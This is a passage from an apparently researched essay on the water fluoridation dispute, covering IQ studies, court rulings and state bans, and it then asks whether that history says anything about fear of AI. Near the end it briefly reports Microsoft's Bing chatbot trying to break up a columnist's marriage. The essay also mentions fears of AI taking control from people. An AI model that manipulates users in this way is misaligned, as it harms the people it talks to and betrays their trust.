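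The study is only weak evidence that the link is causal. Aegis Dental Network's *Prenatal fluoride exposure may be linked to lower fluid reasoning* reports that 17 percent of the children had prenatal levels of 0.7 mg/L or more, so the estimated decline depends mainly on some 430 children. The researchers adjusted for factors including parents' education and smoking, but stressed that their observational study cannot prove that fluoride caused the difference.

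Studies of behavior conflict too. University of Florida's *Study explores association between fluoride exposure in pregnancy and neurobehavioral issues* (2024) reported that among 229 mothers and children in one American community, higher fluoride in pregnancy was associated with more behavioral problems at age 3. Hernandez, Nigra and colleagues (2026), in *Prenatal Water Fluoride Exposure and Children's Behavioral Problems*, expected to find the same in 5,520 American children and did not. For each additional 0.5 mg/L of fluoride in the water, scores for anxiety and similar problems were 0.15 points lower and scores for aggression and similar problems were 0.06 points higher, on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation. The two studies measured fluoride differently, the smaller one in the mothers' urine and the larger one in the water supply. Hernandez and colleagues drew on the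 same national research program as the August study, and three researchers worked on both.

Studies from other countries do not settle the matter. The European review *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water* describes a Korean study of 52,872 children that found no link between being born in a fluoridated area and development at age 6. It also describes a Canadian study of 435 infants in which poorer eyesight was associated with more fluoride in the water but not with more fluoride in the mothers' urine. The meeting report *International fluoride symposium* describes a study in the Basque Country in which boys whose mothers had more fluoride in their urine had higher IQ scores at age 4, but girls did not. Few people believe that fluoride raises boys' intelligence, so results like this suggest that differences between families can produce associations of this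 size in either direction.

### The benefit has shrunk

Fluoridation appears to prevent less decay now than it did in Newburgh, which makes the safety dispute matter more. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, updated its assessment in October 2024. In studies from 1975 or earlier, fluoridation prevented an average of 2.1 decayed baby teeth per child. In later studies it prevented 0.24, and the margin of error included the possibility of no benefit. The reviewers had low confidence in the newer figure because it came from only two studies.

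Fluoride toothpaste, which became common in the 1970s, probably caused the drop. CBS News' *Federal court rules against EPA in lawsuit over fluoride in water* notes that critics cite toothpaste as a reason to stop treating the water, while the CDC has argued that fluoridation remains the most cost-effective way to reach everyone, whatever their income or education. Children who rarely brush their teeth or see a dentist may benefit more than the average suggests.

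Evidence from Calgary suggests that fluoridation still prevents some tooth decay. The city stopped fluoridating its water in 2011, while Edmonton, in the same Canadian province, continued. Seven or eight years later, Lindsay McLaren and colleagues found decay in the baby teeth of 65 percent of second-grade children in Calgary and 55 percent in Edmonton. They observed this difference directly, but they compared only two cities, so some other difference between the two could account for part of the gap. Calgary resumed fluoridation in 2025. For the United States, Sung Eun Choi and Lisa Simon estimated in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 that ending fluoridation would produce 25.4 million more decayed teeth in children over five years, at a cost of $9.8 billion. Their estimate comes from a simulation, and its accuracy depends on the benefit they assumed fluoridation has.

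### How a judge found an "unreasonable risk"

In 2016, the environmental group Food & Water Watch, along with several anti-fluoridation groups and individuals, petitioned the EPA to ban the addition of fluoride to drinking water. They filed under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires the EPA to regulate a chemical that poses an unreasonable risk. The EPA refused, and they sued. In such a case the judge weighs the evidence himself and need not defer to the agency. After two trials, Judge Edward Chen ruled for the plaintiffs on September 24, 2024, as Food & Water Watch announced in *Victory! Court Requires EPA to Strengthen Regulations on Fluoride in Drinking Water* (2024).

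Chen's ruling, *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), depends on the distinction between a hazard and a risk. The hazard level is the dose at which a chemical does harm. People vary in sensitivity, so the EPA normally wants exposure to stay below a tenth of that dose. If exposure is higher, the chemical poses a risk, even if nobody has observed harm at the dose people actually receive.

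For fluoride, Chen took a hazard level of 4 mg/L, where he found little dispute that more fluoride goes with lower IQ. He considered this generous to the EPA, since the NTP had drawn its line at 1.5. The rest is simple division:

- 4 mg/L ÷ 10 = 0.4 mg/L, the highest level with an adequate margin.
- 0.7 mg/L ÷ 0.4 mg/L = 1.75, so American cities add nearly twice that amount.

Chen thought the margin should be a factor of 100, because 4 mg/L was the lowest dose at which researchers had observed harm, not a dose they had found safe. That would put the limit at 0.04 mg/L. Much untreated water contains more fluoride than this. The water in Cameron, the low-fluoride town that researchers compared with Bartlett, had ten times that limit.

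Chen's second calculation did imply harm at ordinary exposures. Toxicologists had pooled several studies of mothers and children and estimated that a child loses one IQ point for each 0.28 mg/L of fluoride in the mother's urine during pregnancy. The median for pregnant American women was 0.8 mg/L, and more heavily exposed women had 1.89 mg/L. The EPA objected that urine reflects fluoride from every source. Chen answered that the law allows him to consider total exposure and that drinking water is probably the largest contributor. His calculation assumes that the effect remains proportional to exposure even at low doses, where the evidence is weakest.

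Chen wrote that his finding "does not conclude with certainty that fluoridated water is injurious". He ordered the EPA to respond to the risk but let the agency choose how, with options ranging from a warning label to a ban. The law also required him to judge the risk without considering costs or other factors, so he could not weigh it against the benefit to teeth. A tenfold margin makes sense for an industrial solvent, but for a substance that people add to water on purpose, it can rule out the useful dose before anyone has shown that dose to be harmful.

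### The reversal

The EPA appealed, and on May 21, 2026 three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out Chen's decision because of how he had run the case. After the first trial in June 2020, he put the case on hold to wait for the NTP's review, which both sides had agreed not to use at trial. Both sides later asked him to decide on the evidence he already had, but he insisted on new evidence and held a second trial. In *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the judges held that he had taken over the parties' job of choosing the evidence.

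The American Dental Association's *Court of Appeals Rules EPA Case 'Commandeered' by Lower Court* (2026) applauded the decision, but the ruling did not endorse fluoridation. Borst (2026), in *EPA's bid to toss fluoride ruling faces judges' skepticism*, reported that the government's lawyers did not challenge the science at the March hearing. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* called the decision "important, but narrow", since the judges never considered whether 0.7 mg/L is safe.

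Chen must now rule again using only the evidence from the first trial. He must also reconsider whether the plaintiffs have standing, meaning a personal stake that entitles them to sue. E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA* notes that the limit on evidence excludes the final NTP review and everything published between the trials. It also excludes Warren's reassuring results and the worrying ones from August 2026. His decision will therefore reflect little of the current science.

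The plaintiffs considered going to the Supreme Court. In *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari*, their lawyers, Connett and Reeves (2026), asked for more time partly because they were waiting for the appeals judges to clarify what evidence on standing Chen could consider. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) shows that Justice Elena Kagan gave them until October 18, and as of August 24 it listed no petition. Natural News' *Appeals court reversal on fluoride ruling faces rehearing challenge* (2026) says that they asked the appeals court for a rehearing on November 12, but the website has a long record of false health claims and its report is unconfirmed.

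### Bans, stalled bills and another federal review

Politicians acted before the courts had finished. Utah became the first state to ban fluoridation in March 2025, and Florida followed in May. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of fluoridation, praised Utah and said in April 2025 that he would tell the CDC to stop recommending the practice. Scientific American's *Fluoride in Tap Water Not Linked to Lower Child IQ* presented Warren's study as a challenge to Kennedy's claim that fluoridated water may harm cognition.

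The movement has had less success in other legislatures. On December 1, Terrell complained in the John Birch Society's magazine that dental and public health groups had "diluted or killed" legislation to restrict fluoridation (*Bills to Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down*, 2026). The society has reason to want such bills to pass, so the admission in its magazine that many are failing is fairly credible. Some officials are trying other routes. In October, the Texas comptroller, Don Huffines, announced a review of fluoridation on financial, moral and health grounds (Rykowski, *Texas Comptroller to Review Fluoridation*, 2026).

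The EPA is conducting its own review, even though it fought Chen's order to act. On August 4, 2026, it released the protocol for a new assessment of fluoride's toxicity, according to Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride*. The protocol describes how the agency will select and judge studies, and contains no findings. The assessment falls under the Safe Drinking Water Act, which currently allows a water system to contain up to 4 mg/L of fluoride. Lowering that limit to 1.5 mg/L would affect places with high natural fluoride without affecting fluoridation. A limit below 0.7 mg/L would end fluoridation as cities now practice it.

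### Were the opponents right?

The claim that fluoridation was a plot is as unsupported as it was in 1952. None of the new studies is about anyone's motives, and the historical record does not support the claim either. H. Trendley Dean, whose research led to fluoridation, had argued for waiting. Critics can fairly accuse the officials who overruled him of haste, but those officials were impatient to prevent tooth decay.

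The claim that fluoridation is safe has held up better, but it depends on the dose. Fluoride appears to be harmful at levels that federal researchers once found reassuring, and the evidence on children's IQ above 1.5 mg/L is strong enough to take seriously. Nobody has shown that it does harm at 0.7 mg/L. American studies have had conflicting results, and the one that found lower scores implies a very small effect at that level. The evidence does not prove that fluoridation is harmful on balance, which was Hofstadter's condition for vindicating the opponents on substance. But if the benefit is now only a quarter of a tooth per child, even a small risk to the brain could outweigh it, so the question needs better studies.

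Florence Birmingham had no evidence when she told the Cambridge city council that fluoride weakened minds, and she thought communists were behind fluoridation, though her claim sounds prescient today. Clive McCay was right that the research of his day could not rule out harms that developed slowly, though he did not predict an effect on IQ.

Evidence can make the consent objection more or less pressing. Overriding objectors is harder to justify if fluoridation saves an average of a quarter of a tooth from decay than if it saves two, and easier to justify if the water is safe. But no study can determine how much benefit to some people justifies treating others who refuse. When Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, signed his state's ban, he objected to "forced medication", not to people using fluoride on their teeth, so even a perfect trial showing no effect on IQ would not address his objection.

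In the 1950s, opponents demanded that towns be allowed to vote on fluoridation. Utah and Florida now forbid a town to fluoridate even if most of its residents would vote for it. These bans may satisfy people who think each person must agree to treatment, but not those who think the town should decide.

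## How far the episode bears on fear of AI

Fluoridation is a stock example of irrational fear, but few writers, if any, seem to have explicitly compared it to fear of AI. People who think fear of AI is overblown usually cite other scares. Harsanyi (2026), in *Luddites, Deploying Junk Science and Scaremongering, Are Winning the Debate*, likens the alarm over AI data centers to the earlier panic over fracking. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, use electricity and nuclear power as their examples and do not mention fluoridation. Any detailed comparison between fluoridation and AI is therefore a reconstruction from what such critics say about past scares in general.

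### The technopanic argument

Critics of technology fears call a reaction a "technopanic" when they think it is out of proportion to the danger. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues formally define the term more neutrally, as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to a new technology, whether or not the responses are justified. They concede that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue calmly. They object to talk of human extinction, which they think draws attention away from more immediate problems and frightens politicians into bad laws.

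They attribute the panic about AI to those who gain from it. An editor at the Guardian reported that worst-case scenarios for AI drew five times as many readers as best-case ones. AI companies benefit when people believe their products are powerful enough to be frightening. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, has spent nearly half a billion dollars training people to work on the danger of "rogue AI". Politicians then respond to the coverage. State legislators had introduced about 90 bills on AI by mid-2023 and nearly 600 by April 2024.

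These incentives are a good reason to check what the alarmed people say, but they don't show that any of it is false. Some opponents of fluoridation correctly pointed out that Alcoa had fluoride to sell, but that had no bearing on whether fluoride was toxic.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also expect the fear to pass. They borrow a "panic cycle" from Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, in which fear of a technology rises, peaks, and fades as people get used to it and see its benefits. Driverless cars seem to follow this pattern, as City Journal reports that support for them surged in San Francisco as more people used them. Data centers have not followed it so far, and Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*, argued in June that the backlash against them was just getting started. Fluoridation is also a poor fit, since Utah and Florida banned it after Americans had been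 drinking fluoridated water for eighty years.

The two historical examples also fit the technopanic argument imperfectly. New Yorkers of the 1880s panicked about overhead electric wires, which did kill people. The city forced companies to put the wires underground, and electricity still spread. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues blame fear of radiation for the loss of decades of cheap nuclear energy. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, give more weight to economic causes. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished nuclear plants and canceled nine. Public opposition was part of the reason, but borrowing had also become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast.

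### From one scare to another

Applied to fluoridation, the dismissive argument would run roughly as follows:

1. Many people feared fluoridation.
2. Their fear was baseless.
3. Fear of AI resembles it in the ways that matter.
4. So fear of AI is probably baseless too.

Many people feared fluoridation. The claim that communists were behind it can fairly be called baseless, but the worry about small doses over a lifetime and the objection to treating people without their consent cannot.

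A critic who wants to compare fear of AI to a baseless fear therefore has to use the belief that fluoridation was a communist plot, and none of the main warnings about AI closely resembles that belief. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, worries that powerful AI systems will take control from people. Companies are building these systems openly and advertising them. Hinton could be quite wrong about what they will do, but unlike General Ripper in *Dr. Strangelove*, he is not imagining a secret plot.

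A fear that does not come true may also have had a basis. Hansen and Tickner describe the swine flu scare of 1976, which began when a new flu strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and a major epidemic had followed every earlier new strain. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country and reached 40 million people before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The vaccination program caused some deaths, but Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, given what officials knew at the time.

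Even if every fear about fluoridation had been foolish, that would show only that people sometimes fear a harmless technology, which nobody disputes. People have also been too relaxed about dangerous ones, such as leaded gasoline and cigarettes. Citing leaded gasoline to conclude that AI will be a disaster would be just as sound as citing fluoridation to conclude that fear of AI is misplaced. To use fluoridation as evidence against that fear, the critic has to show either that false alarms are much more common than real ones or that AI resembles fluoridation more than it resembles leaded gasoline.

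### Hand-picked scares

Whether a longer list of failed fears is evidence that false alarms are the norm depends on how the writer chose the examples. Suppose the public has feared 100 new technologies, and 60 of the fears proved false. A writer who wants to reassure people picks five of the 60. The same writer could have produced an equally impressive list if 90 of the fears had been false, or only five, so readers can't use the list to judge how often such fears prove false.

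If five fears drawn at random from the 100 all proved false, that would be a real reason to think that most fears are mistaken. Such a draw would happen about 58 percent of the time if 90 of the 100 were false, but only about 7 percent of the time if 60 were.

Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that others had called false alarms or overregulation, many of them from a few books on the subject, and compared each with the current science. One was fluoridated water, which Lieberman and Kwon had listed in a 1998 collection of "unfounded health scares."

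| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Science still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that never led to regulation | 11 | Fluoridated water |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The most useful result is the 28 risks that were real, including the hole in the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. Each was in the study because someone had cited it as an example of overreaction. A reader who trusted the original lists would have been wrong about nearly a third of the cases.

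The figure of four false alarms is less impressive than Hansen and Tickner make it sound. They counted a scare as a false alarm only if a government had regulated in response and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the danger was not real. Large studies found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, but Hansen and Tickner put that scare in the "never regulated" group because health agencies had never restricted the vaccine. A critic writing for Cambridge Network objected to this definition and called the confidence threshold subjective.

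The objection is fair, but not all eleven unregulated alarms were false. One concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. Even if all eleven were counted as false, real risks would outnumber false alarms by 28 to 15. If the 32 unsettled cases also turned out to be harmless, false alarms would outnumber real risks by 47 to 28. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their study is good evidence that lists of false alarms are unreliable, but it cannot show what share of all fears prove false.

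A repeat of the exercise today would probably put fluoridation in a different group. Utah and Florida have now acted on the alarm, so the alarm no longer counts as unregulated. It would count as a false alarm only if the evidence gave high confidence that fluoride at 0.7 mg/L is harmless, which is hard to argue when the American studies conflict. Fluoridation would most likely join the unsettled cases, which makes it a poor example for showing that public fears come to nothing.

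### What a fair comparison could add

Defenders of the dismissive argument can rightly reply that past fears are some evidence about new ones. A reference class is a set of past cases used to judge how likely an outcome is in a new case. If someone built one by listing feared technologies without knowing how each had turned out, and two thirds of the fears proved unfounded, then one third would be a sensible starting estimate of the chance that the next fear is justified. It would be odd to ignore that estimate just because other people had cherry-picked their examples.

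Deciding which class AI belongs in is difficult. It could be grouped with substances people feared in food and water, machines people expected to destroy jobs, or technologies whose own inventors thought them dangerous. These classes might give very different estimates, and a critic who tries several and reports the most convenient one is cherry-picking again.

Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but this is weaker evidence against new predictions than it looks, because nobody would be around to record a correct one. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who warned in 1951 that human life might end before the century did unless a single world government controlled all the major weapons. No such government appeared and people survived, so Russell was evidently wrong that only his remedy would work. Such failures still count against the claim that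 extinction is nearly certain every time a powerful technology appears.

Direct evidence about a technology should replace a starting estimate based on past scares. The study of Bartlett, Texas, was a better answer to opponents of fluoridation than a history of other scares could have been. For driverless cars, City Journal cites research that Waymo's taxis are up to 96 percent less likely than comparable human-driven cars to be in a crash that injures someone. If that figure is sound, it is much better evidence about whether to fear a Waymo than the scares over fluoridation, fracking and electricity combined.

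### Where the two cases differ

The main health bodies supported fluoridation in the 1950s, whereas some of the most prominent AI experts are warning about AI. In May 2023 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A voter who followed the leading authorities would have accepted fluoridation, but would now take the danger of AI seriously.

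There are experts on the other side as well. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, who called the people predicting doom a fringe group within the field. They also cite interviews with early signers of another 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Most of those interviewed did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. Knowing how to build an AI system also does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world. The experts' concern is respectable, as Clive McCay's was, but their warnings do not show that it is correct.

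The two cases also differ in what had gone wrong by the time people became afraid. The one side effect of fluoridation that dentists could see was staining, which they could predict from the dose. AI developers can't predict their systems' behavior as reliably. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot unsettled Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, by trying to break up his marriage in a long conversation that Microsoft had not planned or foreseen. This was more embarrassing than dangerous, but AI systems have since become much more capable and can carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, so a developer's failure to predict their behavior matters more now. None of this proves that AI could cause extinction, which would take a far greater loss of control than the Bing conversation involved.

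Weiss-Blatt and colleagues advise policymakers to respond to actual harms, not hypothetical ones. This would have been tolerable advice for fluoridation, because the harm in dispute is at most a few IQ points for a typical child, and a city that learned of it could stop fluoridating, as dozens had by 1957. Stopping would protect later children, though it would not restore any IQ points already lost.

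Some uses of AI are as easy to reverse as fluoridation. Italy banned ChatGPT in April 2023 over privacy and let it back about a month later. But once a company publishes the files needed to run a model, it cannot recall the copies, and nobody could undo the loss of control that Hinton fears. Bengio said that with an existential risk "we may have one chance". If he is right about the kind of danger, acting only after harm occurs would be too late.

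Whether a fear can be safely ignored depends on the size of the possible harm as well as its probability. Most people could reasonably ignore a 1 percent chance of faintly stained teeth, but hardly anyone should ignore a 1 percent chance of extinction. Critics who show that fear of AI is probably mistaken have therefore not shown that it is safe to ignore, although the same argument would be enough to dismiss many fears of smaller harms.

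This reasoning can go badly wrong, as it did for General Ripper, who also thought that everything was at stake and never asked how likely his theory was. A critic might see Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of research on AI alignment, as his counterpart today. In a 2023 essay for Time, Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He accepted some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. The resemblance is limited, since Yudkowsky was asking governments to agree on a policy and enforce it, while Ripper acted alone. But Weiss-Blatt and colleagues are right that drastic remedies carry their own dangers, and that people who propose them should have to weigh those dangers. It would still be a mistake to judge everyone who worries about AI by the most extreme proposal, as supporters of fluoridation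 often judged their opponents by the talk of a communist plot.

The two cases are closer on consent. People can refuse to use a chatbot, much as they could buy bottled water, but they can't stop an employer or a government office from using AI on them, and nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI will probably turn out well can still object that a few companies are deciding for everybody, much as Lederberg's voters could think fluoride safe and still hesitate to force it on their neighbors.

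### Data centers and the local vote

Fluoridation may be more useful for understanding why people resist a technology than for judging whether they are right. Peter Sandman traced much of the outrage over fluoridation to the way officials behaved. The closest parallel in AI is the fight over data centers, which, like fluoridation, arrive one town at a time. This parallel is an inference from the two histories and does not come from the writing on data centers.

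Developers have proposed more than 30 data center projects in Michigan in two years, according to a land-use scholar writing in Fortune (2026). Critics attacked Governor Gretchen Whitmer for posing with executives at a construction site. When the planning board in Orangetown, New York, abruptly canceled a meeting about a proposed data center, residents rallied outside the town hall (pictured in Mural's article) because they thought the board was denying them a hearing. One of the groups at the rally was Food & Water Watch, which also brought the lawsuit against fluoridation.

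The canceled meeting resembles the council's secret order in Stevens Point, because in both places officials gave their opponents a grievance unrelated to the technology's safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a similar effect in Pennsylvania, where police had been monitoring activists against data centers. Karen Feridun, who founded one of the groups, said the monitoring was feeding fears that the government would use AI for wider domestic surveillance. The columnist added that Feridun, as far as anyone could tell, spoke no Mandarin, apparently mocking the idea that China was behind the protests. In the 1950s, fluoridation's opponents were the ones who suspected foreign involvement.

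Not all of this opposition is fear of AI. The Fulcrum's *Your town could be next* (2026) opens with an imagined family who shut their windows against the constant hum of a data center next door, and it also includes complaints about water and electricity. An engineer can measure all three. Some residents would presumably object just as strongly to a noisy warehouse. Harsanyi's comparison with fracking does not answer these complaints, because a town can check how much water a particular data center will use without knowing whether people were right about fracking.

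The history of fluoridation only modestly supports the idea that low trust produces fear. Fluoridation also did badly in cities where citizens could easily force a referendum, so giving people more say over data centers might lead to more rejections. That would disappoint an official who hoped consultation would persuade people, but it is no objection for someone who thinks the town should decide.

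A vote on a data center also decides less than a vote on fluoride did. When Stevens Point rejected fluoridation, its residents stopped getting fluoride from the waterworks. A town that rejects a data center can avoid the noise and save its water, but the company can build somewhere else, and residents will still be affected by whatever AI does to their jobs or safety. For people who mainly object to AI itself, the local ballot may be the only vote available, even though it cannot give them what they want.
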